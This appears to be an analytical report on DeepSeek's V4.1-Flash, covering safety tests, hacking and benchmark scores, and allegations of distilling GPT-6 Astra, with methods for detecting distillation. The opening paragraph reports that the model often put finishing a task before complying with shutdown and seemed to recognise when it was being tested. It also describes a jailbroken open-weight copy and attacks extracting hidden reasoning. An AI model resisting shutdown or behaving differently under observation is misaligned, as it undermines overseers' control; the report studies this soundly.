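The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model usually obeys a clear rule about shutdown but often puts finishing the task first when it has none. Fangcun found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The group ran its tests through the public API from October 4 to October 25, and the API served the launch version for the first 13 days, so some of the results may describe the older weights.

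All the evidence on hacking ability comes from the launch version of V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek reported that it scored 88.1 on CyberGym, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5, but 62.8 on SEC-Bench Pro, behind Sol's 74.3. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, it scored 15.3, far above V4-Flash's 1.8 but well below Sol's 33.7.

The security company Enclave got a more striking result on its own benchmark. Its co-founder, Tsarimi (2026), reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* that the launch version took control of all 11 vulnerable targets and none of the four repaired ones. The accepted runs cost $4.65 in total. A review of the logs found that five of the 11 successes used routes the testers had not planned. Those attacks still worked, but the perfect score did not mean that the model had solved every problem the testers set.

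Refusal test results are also limited because the weights are open, so they may not apply to modified copies of the model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that a modified public copy of V4.1-Flash refused one of 100 harmful prompts on JailbreakBench, compared with 98 for the original, and did no worse on two capability tests.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside safety assessment of the August version of V4-Pro, and had no power to revise or veto its findings. Those findings do not carry over to V4.1-Flash because the two models have different architectures.

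### Benchmark scores and practical ability

A model can do better on published tests than in ordinary work if its developer trains it on similar tasks or in the software the tests use. There is some evidence of this for V4.1-Flash, most of it from the launch version.

The model's score depends heavily on the harness. On DeepSWE, the launch version scored 74.2 in mini-SWE, but 69.8 in Claude Code, 65.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 65.5 in OpenCode. Mini-SWE is the test's official harness, so DeepSeek did not choose it to raise the score. Still, a programmer who uses Codex should expect performance closer to 66 than to 74. DeepSeek says the 1017 version improved across several harnesses, but its release note and change log contain no comparable breakdown.

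DeepSeek reported a score of 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the launch version, but outside testing by Vals AI measured 74.5. Vals ran the model at "high" effort instead of the maximum, which explains part of the gap. The harness may explain another part, but the model scored 84.1 with even the worst of the eight harness set-ups DeepSeek tried. Despite the lower score, Vals ranked the model second among open-weight models on this test.

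Results on a familiar test can hide differences between models, as successive versions of Terminal-Bench show. These are the scores from DeepSeek's model card, with the 1017 result added.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
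| V4.1-Flash, launch version | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| V4.1-Flash, 1017 version | | | 42.3 |

On version 2.1, all five models with a score are within 2.4 points of each other and the launch version leads, but on version 4.0 it ranks fourth of the five. A simpler explanation than tuning to the older tasks is that version 2.1 had become too easy to separate good models, though DeepSeek could also have tuned the model to those tasks. The October upgrade scores much higher on version 4.0, passing both GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese competitor. One would not expect that improvement if DeepSeek had only tuned the model to old tests, but it does not rule out training on tasks that closely resemble those in version 4.0.

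Longer and broader jobs are still hard for the model. Even the 1017 version fails about two thirds of Agents' Last Exam and most of ProgramBench. Its memory for facts may also be limited. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scored 42.3 on a test of short factual questions, while the much larger V4-Pro scored 55.2. On a test of long documents, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 and V4-Pro scored 51.5. More post-training can improve how the model uses its stored knowledge, and a search tool can fill many of the gaps, but neither is likely to give it as much stored knowledge as a larger model.

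The best evidence that the October gains are real comes from tests that DeepSeek did not report. Three of the ten tests in the Artificial Analysis index have counterparts in DeepSeek's October list: Terminal-Bench 4.0, Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench. If all ten counted equally, DeepSeek's gains on those three would raise the index by about 2.3 points. The index actually rose five points, so some of the rise probably came from the other seven tests, which cover subjects such as physics problems, professional documents and long texts. This is only a rough check, because Artificial Analysis weights its tests and runs its own versions of them.

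Arena's results support the same conclusion, since its users bring their own tasks. Developers also adopted the model quickly. AsiaOne, citing Fangcun, reported that the model processed 33.6 trillion tokens in the week after release through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. That made the 1017 version the most-used model on the platform, although low prices and curiosity about a new release could explain much of that use.

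DeepSeek's scores probably overstate how often the model will succeed for a customer who uses ordinary settings and a different harness. The rank these scores give it among open models does not seem inflated, because outside testers ranked it nearly the same on their own tasks.

On October 20, Arena ranked the 1017 version 11th among all models, open and closed, according to DoNews. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol four weeks later, so DeepSeek's model has probably dropped in the overall ranking.

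## What The Information reported and how the companies responded

On October 28, eleven days after DeepSeek released the 1017 version, The Information reported that DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train it. The outlet made the same claim about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been released the week before. As of October 29, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented, according to RYT9's *ศึก AI สหรัฐฯ-จีนระอุ* (2026), a Thai-language report by the news agency InfoQuest.

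### The claims in the October 28 article

The Information's headline called Astra the top distillation target for China's AI labs, but the agency accounts name only DeepSeek and Moonshot and give no figures comparing Astra with other teacher models. The Information also described Chinese labs that want to extract Astra's capabilities as a growing group of OpenAI customers. If so, this would be distillation rather than theft, because the labs got their data by using the service, directly or through an intermediary, and did not break into OpenAI's systems. That description does not establish whether OpenAI knew who these customers were.

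According to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, the developers "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs, and both models "benefited" from distilling Astra. These are separate claims, because heavy use doesn't guarantee a large benefit. A developer could take half its worked examples from Astra and gain little if its own reinforcement learning would have taught the model the same skills. A few thousand solutions to problems the model always failed might help much more.

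The Reuters summary does not mention how many people with direct knowledge The Information spoke to or where they worked. These details are important because a source could fairly claim direct knowledge of the matter while knowing only part of it. An engineer at DeepSeek could have seen the training data. An OpenAI employee could have seen suspicious traffic, but would have had to infer what DeepSeek did with the answers. Someone who sold access to Astra might know only who paid for it.

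The full agency account on RYT9 leaves out much of what is needed to judge the claim. It gives no number of prompts or tokens, so "heavily" is the only indication of scale. It also doesn't say when the data was collected, but OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, so DeepSeek had at most 44 days to collect outputs, filter them, train on them and test the result before October 17. Moonshot had up to about a week more. The reported claim does not cover the launch version of V4.1-Flash, which came out one week after Astra.

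RYT9's account also leaves out what kind of data the developers collected, such as final answers, records of agents at work or extracted reasoning traces, and at which stage of training DeepSeek used it.

### How other outlets worded the claim

Later accounts changed the wording, but none weakened "relied heavily" to "partly". RYT9 used an equally strong Thai phrase meaning "relied greatly on". But it omitted the reference to people with direct knowledge, so its readers would not learn that the claim depends on unnamed sources.

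Two other outlets chose the weaker verb "used", which appears in the headline of Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the summary of IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). The word could describe anything from a single experiment to heavy reliance. IBTimes UK's headline is stronger in another respect, with an accusation that the companies copied Astra's capabilities through "distillation attacks". Training on a model's outputs does not necessarily reproduce its capabilities, and the 1017 version is still well behind Astra on command-line work.

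IBTimes UK cautioned that the allegations came largely from anonymous sources and from statements by American AI providers, and that no publicly available technical evidence had verified them. Reuters and InfoQuest both credited The Information, so their accounts repeat its report rather than independently confirm it.

### Replies from the companies and the Chinese government

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's silence on October 29 means little, because companies often need more than a day to answer a report like this. Chinese-language news coverage does not seem to contain a later reply from either company. DeepSeek kept publishing product news until at least November 13 but did not discuss where the training data came from.

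Even a long silence from DeepSeek would be weak evidence, because the company has reasons to say nothing whether the report is true or false. An admission could expose it to legal and political trouble in the United States, and a denial would invite demands to see the training data, which few developers publish. OpenAI can more easily confirm part of the story, since it can search its own records for large-scale collection, but it may not want to reveal what it can detect or admit that a competitor collected so much from its newest model.

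The Chinese government does not seem to have commented on the October report. Its nearest statements date from September 9 and respond to an American advisory issued the day before. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried the replies in *美三機構聯合指控中國AI企業“工業規模蒸餾* (2026). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said Chinese AI was the product of technological self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations.

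A commerce ministry spokesperson went further, saying that the allegations had no basis in fact or law and that Washington was politicising ordinary technical and commercial questions. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a reason to hold back Chinese AI companies. These statements show how the government generally responds to such accusations. They cannot be a reply to the claim about the 1017 version, which did not exist until five weeks later.

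### OpenAI's September 30 post

OpenAI's most closely related statement also came before the October report. On September 30 it published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI said the operators made the hidden reasoning visible by manipulating their interactions with the models, and that they did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

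*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the security news site CyberScoop, gives the fullest figures. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the pattern of extraction. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation.

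These figures suggest a campaign that spread a modest number of prompts over many accounts, averaging four per user over the two days. If every prompt had yielded a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens, a length invented for this example, the two days would have produced 320 million tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the 45 trillion tokens used in V4.1-Flash's first stage of training, but it would be a substantial collection of worked examples for post-training. Johnson doesn't give a total for the whole month or say how many of the attempts succeeded.

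By OpenAI's dates, the campaign that began in July did not target Astra, because OpenAI stopped it more than five weeks before starting to release the model on September 3. RYT9 and Hindustan Times both mentioned the campaign and its July start next to the claim about Astra, and RYT9 did not say when the campaign ended. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had already confirmed part of The Information's report, but OpenAI's post concerned earlier models.

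OpenAI may not have closed every similar route when it stopped the July campaign. Johnson reports that in August outside researchers told the company about a similar weakness. OpenAI has since fixed it, but the article does not give the date of the fix, so it is unclear whether Astra was ever exposed. The company also banned the accounts involved, tightened its controls on new accounts and expanded its monitoring. It believes models from other developers have the same weakness, and it shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

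### The evidence against Moonshot

OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for what it called a "core cluster" of the July activity, but was not sure that all the activity was related. The post supports the claim that someone was trying to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning on a large scale in the summer of 2026. It is not evidence against DeepSeek, because in Johnson's account, Moonshot is the only developer that OpenAI connected with the campaign.

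The case against Moonshot itself is hard to assess because outsiders have only OpenAI's word about a competitor. Johnson found no technical evidence in the post for the attribution, and OpenAI told CyberScoop that it would not share more "for security reasons". Such secrecy can be reasonable, since a company that publishes how it identified one operator also shows the next one what to avoid.

News summaries made the accusation sound firmer than it was. Johnson reports that OpenAI's wording concerned individuals acting for Moonshot and one cluster of activity. A caption in Hindustan Times changed the "core cluster" to a significant part of the campaign. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, a brief Semafor item, wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models.

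Anthropic explained an earlier accusation somewhat more fully. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic wrote that it had linked one of the campaigns to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. It added that Moonshot had later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If both companies are right, Moonshot tried to extract hidden reasoning from two American developers' models within a year, which makes a third attempt, on Astra, easier to believe but is not direct evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro.

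Moonshot has denied a related charge about an earlier model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Soon after its release on July 16, critics suggested that the company had distilled it from other models. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's business with corporate customers, denied on July 21 that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model, the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily reported the next day. Huang attributed the improvement mainly to original changes in the model's design, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and a form of attention whose training compute grows only in proportion to the length of the context.

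Huang's answer does not rule out some use of another model's outputs, since a developer can invent a new architecture and still train partly on a competitor's answers. But Huang did have support on the main point from Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball had publicly attacked K3 because open weights reduce the commercial return on frontier models, and had no obvious reason as an OpenAI executive to credit a competitor, but still thought that distillation could not explain how well K3 performed.

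Most of the July campaign also came too late to help train K3. Moonshot had already released the model when OpenAI counted the 16,000 prompts on July 24 and 25. That material could have gone into Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came three months later. If so, Moonshot would have trained K3.1 Pro on some reasoning from OpenAI's older models as well as any outputs from Astra, and traces of OpenAI's style in the model could come from either source.

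### Anthropic's safeguards and the move to Astra

On October 12, sixteen days before The Information's report, Anthropic announced that it had made Claude much harder to distil. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the number of extracted reasoning tokens as "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is also a cut of 90 to 99 percent.

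Reuters described the drop more precisely. Its figure covers only reasoning tokens, so it does not show whether distillers also collected fewer of Claude's answers.

According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic compared student models trained on complete reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summarised traces. Those trained on complete traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Those trained on summaries still scored 71.8%, 8.6 points lower. The article does not give the students' scores before distillation, so it is unclear how much they learned from Claude in total.

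Anthropic's safeguards restrict who can see or reuse Claude's reasoning, with tighter rules for API accounts opened after August 31. The company also runs classifiers, programs that look for and block extraction attempts, and says their false alarm rate is below 0.1%. It lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and on September 24 it resumed charging them for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started.

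These measures required some legitimate developers to update their software, and a small number will pay for harmless requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It acknowledged that the incentives favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. The same incentives apply to OpenAI if The Information is right that Chinese labs are a growing group of Astra buyers.

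The figure of 90 to 99 percent is uncertain because Anthropic measured it itself, called the evidence early, and can count only the extraction it detects. If a distiller switched to a less conspicuous method and escaped detection, the count would fall even though the distillation continued. The same would happen if a distiller moved from Claude to a competitor's model, so a large fall at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that distillation fell overall.

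Anthropic urged other developers to build similar defences, warning that attackers could otherwise turn to models with weaker protection, according to 许. Two weeks later, IBTimes UK wrote that the reported use of Astra came after Anthropic tightened its defences. This order is consistent with a move from Claude to Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1 to 28 | The campaign against OpenAI's earlier models |
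| August 31 | Cut-off date for Anthropic's tighter rules on new API accounts |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| September 10 | DeepSeek releases the launch version of V4.1-Flash |
| September 24 | Anthropic resumes charging for blocked requests |
| October 12 | Anthropic announces the cut of 90 to 99 percent |
| October 17 | DeepSeek releases the 1017 version |
| October 19 to 25 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
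| October 28 | The Information publishes its report |

But Astra came out only three days after the August cut-off, so the timing doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards drove the developers away from Claude or the developers wanted Astra because it was new and very good at the agent tasks they were trying to improve. Distillers can switch models without being forced to. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect its requests within 24 hours.

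Both explanations could be true, and developers may have had different reasons. Dated figures for extraction from Claude would help to tell the explanations apart. A sharp fall before September 3 would suggest that the safeguards caused it, while a fall that began only after Astra's release would suggest that developers switched to the new model.

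## Whether Astra outputs were used, and how outsiders could tell

DeepSeek probably trained the 1017 version on some of Astra's outputs. The report in The Information is specific and fits what DeepSeek had reason to do. But nobody outside the companies can currently check this, because no one has published account records, training data or a test of the model that would confirm it.

### The case for and against believing the report

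The best reason to believe the report is that it cites people with direct knowledge and names the teacher and both student models. A reporter with only rumours about Chinese labs would have found it safer to write about distillation in general.

DeepSeek also had a motive and the means. The launch version was behind the best American models on long command-line tasks, which Astra did well, and Anthropic was making Claude harder to distil. Astra went on sale about six weeks before the upgrade, which was long enough for a round of post-training. DeepSeek already had a data pipeline, so adding a teacher would have taken little new engineering.

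But DeepSeek's motive and timing would look the same if it had never used Astra's outputs. In July, before Astra was on sale, DeepSeek improved V4-Flash a great deal through post-training alone, and it could have done the same in October. The unnamed sources may also have had a reason to exaggerate, and may never have seen the training data. The evidence for some use of Astra is stronger than the evidence for heavy reliance on it, because only someone who knew the whole data mix could judge how much DeepSeek relied on it.

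### Earlier accusations against DeepSeek

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Just Security reports that OpenAI later told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs.

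Anthropic gave more detail on February 23, 2026. It accused three companies, attributing over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek (about 1% of the total), 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that its marks could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

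In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3 by distilling American models. The advisory lists 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled. It does not list Astra, which was released five days earlier.

The advisory's list of models is hard to reconcile with its dates. The agencies say DeepSeek did this between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Later updates to R1 and V3 could explain part of the mismatch. Even so, the advisory is poor evidence about which teacher model's outputs went into which DeepSeek model.

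### DeepSeek's answers

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during Nature's peer review of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, Scientific American reported. They acknowledged that R1's base model, V3-Base, had been trained on web text, including whatever AI-generated text was there.

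Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a longer version of DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek said it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but had noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model might have picked up knowledge from other companies' models. It also said it had not deliberately added OpenAI-generated text in the last phase of pretraining. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* also reports that, according to DeepSeek, any such use was unintentional.

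This explanation is plausible, but it covers only reasoning examples and pretraining text. DeepSeek also trained R1 on non-reasoning examples it had prepared for V3, and its reported answer to the referees does not cover where those came from. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the referees could not check the answer. The answer also concerns a 2025 model, so it does not apply to the October 2026 one.

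In the same Stanford document, DeepSeek says it obtains some proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under contract. A supplier could use Astra to help write its examples without DeepSeek knowing, so DeepSeek could also have trained on Astra outputs by accident.

DeepSeek has said less about the newer accusations. None of the six companies named in the September advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations and called distillation a common and neutral practice. The ministry could describe distillation that way whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anything.

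### How far past conduct bears on this case

If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, people at DeepSeek had already collected a competitor's outputs at scale. That makes it considerably more plausible that they did the same with Astra, but it does not show that they did, or that the outputs were used to train the 1017 version.

The earlier accusations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and the government agencies probably relied partly on what American companies told them, so the accusations may not be independent. DeepSeek's reputation for distilling can also affect how people interpret new evidence. An OpenAI employee who expects DeepSeek to distil Astra is more likely to attribute a burst of odd traffic to DeepSeek.

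Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that accusations can come before public evidence. In July 2026, AI researchers objected that American claims of intellectual property theft lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, July 22, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Ten weeks later, OpenAI publicly linked people working for Moonshot to an extraction campaign. Even a company with full access to its own records may need months to reach a conclusion.

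### What account records can prove

OpenAI holds the most direct evidence of collection: the prompts, answers, payment details and network addresses. A request for help with data analysis looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic looks for this kind of repetition, along with heavy traffic in the few areas most useful for training.

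Resellers make it harder to identify who is behind the traffic. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The September advisory describes intermediaries that automatically obscure user metadata. OpenAI might therefore detect large-scale collection of Astra's coding transcripts but be unable to connect it to DeepSeek.

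Request volume alone can also mislead, because developers test competitors' models. A full run of the DeepSWE benchmark consists of 452 attempts. If each took 100 requests (an illustrative figure), testing Astra on this one benchmark would produce 45,200 requests. Logs would therefore need to include the content of the requests as well as their number. Even then, they would prove only that someone collected the answers. Proving that DeepSeek trained on those answers would require its training files, testimony from someone who handled those files, or evidence in the model itself.

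### Names, style and shared mistakes

People who suspect distillation often begin by asking the model what it is. An answer of "ChatGPT" is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains many transcripts in which an assistant introduces itself that way. A correct answer is also weak evidence against it, because a developer can teach a model its own name with a small number of training examples.

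Testers can also measure style, such as favourite phrases, the layout of answers or the way a model comments its code. Shared mistakes are usually stronger evidence than shared correct answers, which two good models will often produce independently. If Astra and the 1017 version both invented the same software function, coincidence would be less likely, though they could still have learned the error from the same web page.

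All of these clues are weaker because Astra's text is on the public web, where users post its answers and programmers publish code it wrote. Little of this text can have entered V4.1-Flash's pretraining, since DeepSeek released the launch version only a week after Astra came out. But it could have entered the October post-training through recent code, public collections of model transcripts or a supplier's data. Astra probably also shares habits with OpenAI's earlier models, whose text has been spreading for years, so a match with Astra may be a match with OpenAI models in general.

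Specialised datasets can contain such text even when a general web crawl contains little of it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Of the 346 problems long enough to test, 183 (52.9%) had a 15-word passage somewhere in the training data, but only 8.1% had one in general web text. Most of the matches were in data collected for mathematics. Code written by Astra could likewise reach a developer in a dataset assembled for programming.

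Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens a stylistic match. Let $D$ mean that DeepSeek deliberately trained on Astra's outputs and $M$ that testers find a match. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(\text{not } D \mid M)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability that DeepSeek distilled Astra at 50%, and a match would appear 90% of the time if it had. If public text and family resemblance would produce a match 60% of the time without distillation, the fraction is only 1.5. The table compares this with other findings. All the probabilities are illustrative.

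| Finding | Chance if DeepSeek distilled Astra | Chance if it did not | Probability of distillation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar style, with Astra-like text widely available | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Similar style, with no other source of such text | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% |
| A test detects training on unpublished Astra answers | 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% |
| The same test finds nothing | 0.50 | 0.95 | 34% |

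The test in the third row misses half of all real cases, but a positive result from it is far more informative than the stylistic match in the first row, because a low false-positive rate matters more here than sensitivity. The test's low sensitivity does mean that a negative result leaves a good deal of suspicion in place, as the last row shows.

### Statistical tests for distillation

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) presents a test designed to keep false positives low. The test uses about 200 prompts to rank candidate teachers for a suspect model and measure the margin that indicates distillation. With that many prompts, even a negligible margin can be statistically different from zero in a model that nobody distilled, so the test requires the margin to exceed a threshold set in advance. It reports distillation only if the result is significant at the 5% level on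 two separate sets of prompts and both sets point to the same teacher.

These precautions matter because there are many possible teachers. If a tester compared a model with 20 candidates whose outputs it had never trained on, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Reporting only a match with Astra from such a search would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

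A different approach looks for traces of particular training examples. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a method of this kind on S1, a dataset of questions with reasoning traces and answers. The method had an AUC of 0.855, meaning that it scored a training example above an unused one in about 86% of random pairs. Guessing would give 0.5. Five older methods, designed to detect training data in other settings, scored between 0.435 and 0.474. However, the AUC doesn't show how many false positives a given threshold would produce, and a threshold strict enough for a public accusation could miss many of the training examples. A tester applying the method to the 1017 version would also need to know or guess which questions DeepSeek had used.

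*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, instead tests whether a whole model was distilled from a given teacher. The researchers trained two groups of comparison models, one distilled from the teacher and one independent. They scored every model on how closely it followed the teacher's written reasoning, using measures such as the probability it gave to the text and how certain its predictions were at each token. The two groups' scores did not overlap, so the researchers could set a threshold with a controlled false-positive rate.

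The test completely separated the models that the researchers trained themselves, but it might not do so with a commercial model. DeepSeek may have combined answers from several teacher models, rewritten them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Outsiders also lack Astra's raw reasoning traces. They could use its visible answers instead, but they would have to train new comparison models to find out how well the test worked with them.

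Tests can also miss real exposure. *How Much Is Left Matters* studied a test that gives a model the beginning of a problem and checks whether it can complete the rest from memory. According to earlier work the paper cites, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. The two distilled models in the study showed only 0.2% to 3.4% recall specific to the test problems, though both came from Qwen2.5-Math bases. Distillation may have removed the verbatim memory while leaving the benefit of exposure, but the paper does not treat this as proven.

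Some uses of Astra might leave almost no trace of its text. If DeepSeek had used Astra only to grade its own model's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, the 1017 version would have learned from Astra's judgements without imitating its sentences.

### Watermarks

A provider can also mark its text in advance by using a secret key to make some tokens slightly more likely than others at each position. Readers do not notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and find more of them than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

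*Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for that inheritance using only a model's output. It uses a bank of 1,000 keys so that testers can compare the signal for the provider's real key with the signals for others. To measure false positives, the researchers tried 100 keys on 65 combinations of model and temperature (the setting for how random the output is), none of which involved distillation from the protected teacher. The false positive rate matched the chosen threshold, so a 5% threshold would wrongly flag about one clean model in 20. A provider making a public accusation would want a much stricter threshold.

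Watermark detectors can produce more false positives than expected in some languages. *ByteMark* (2026) applied a detector to human writing, where every detection is false. At a threshold that should produce 2.28% false positives, one version of the score produced 5.1% on Chinese web text and 4.0% on German because it counted repeated phrases as independent evidence. Another version, which counted each distinct case once, did not have this problem. Anyone testing a Chinese developer's model would need to check the error rate in Chinese as well as English.

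OpenAI does not seem to have announced a watermark for Astra's text, and if it has a secret one, only OpenAI can test for it. An ordinary watermark would also appear in answers that users post online, so finding it in the 1017 version's outputs would not by itself prove deliberate distillation. A watermark with a key used only for suspicious accounts would be stronger evidence, because little of that text should reach the public web. The September advisory similarly recommends that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, although the purpose is to make the outputs less useful.

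### Comparing the two DeepSeek versions

The launch version's open weights make the 1017 version easier to investigate than most models. Because the two share a tokenizer, testers can give both the same Astra answer and compare the probabilities directly. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the change per token is

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\log p_{1017}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{launch}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

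A positive value means that the upgrade made the answer more probable. That alone is weak evidence of distillation, because a model that gets better at programming will assign higher probability to good code regardless of who wrote it. Testers would need to take the same measurement for answers from Claude and other possible teachers. If the upgrade raised the probability of Astra's answers much more than that of the others, distillation would be a better explanation than general improvement, though training on publicly available Astra text could also have caused the difference.

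OpenAI could run a stronger version by combining the weights with its own logs. It could compare answers it had sent to suspected accounts with fresh Astra answers to similar prompts. If the average gain were 0.10 for both groups, the upgrade would have moved towards Astra's kind of answer, with no sign that it had learned from the collected answers. If the gain were 0.25 for the collected answers and 0.10 for the fresh ones, DeepSeek would probably have trained on the collected answers. Both groups share Astra's style, so neither stylistic similarity nor general improvement would explain the gap. OpenAI would also have to exclude answers that customers had posted online.

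No outside group seems to have published this comparison or any other distillation test of the 1017 version. A laboratory with a server large enough to hold the weights could do the public part by buying a few thousand Astra answers. For the more decisive part, OpenAI would have to give an independent tester the answers that the suspected accounts received, or DeepSeek would have to let one examine its October training data.

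## How much of the improvement Astra's outputs could explain

If DeepSeek trained the 1017 version on Astra's outputs, those outputs may explain a good part of the October gain but very little of the model's overall ability. Most of that ability was already in the launch version, which DeepSeek finished within days of Astra's release. DeepSeek had also made a large gain through post-training alone in July, before Astra was on sale.

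The dispute is therefore about whether Astra's outputs or DeepSeek's own post-training produced most of the October gain. No published account of The Information's report includes a figure for Astra's share.

### What the dates allow

OpenAI began to release Astra on September 3. vLLM dates the launch weights of V4.1-Flash to September 9. DeepSeek announced the model on September 10 and released the 1017 version 37 days later. The two versions have the same architecture, so any real difference in their scores comes from how DeepSeek changed the weights. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose by 11.1 points, which is the combined effect of Astra's outputs and everything else DeepSeek did between the two versions.

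This argument assumes that the launch version contained no Astra data. It could have contained a little, because DeepSeek had six days. DeepSeek knew about Astra by then, since its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, names Astra in the conclusion as one of the top models that V4.1-Flash approaches. But six days is very little time to collect answers, train on them, run the later stages of post-training and test the result. If the launch version did contain some Astra data, the October difference understates Astra's total contribution.

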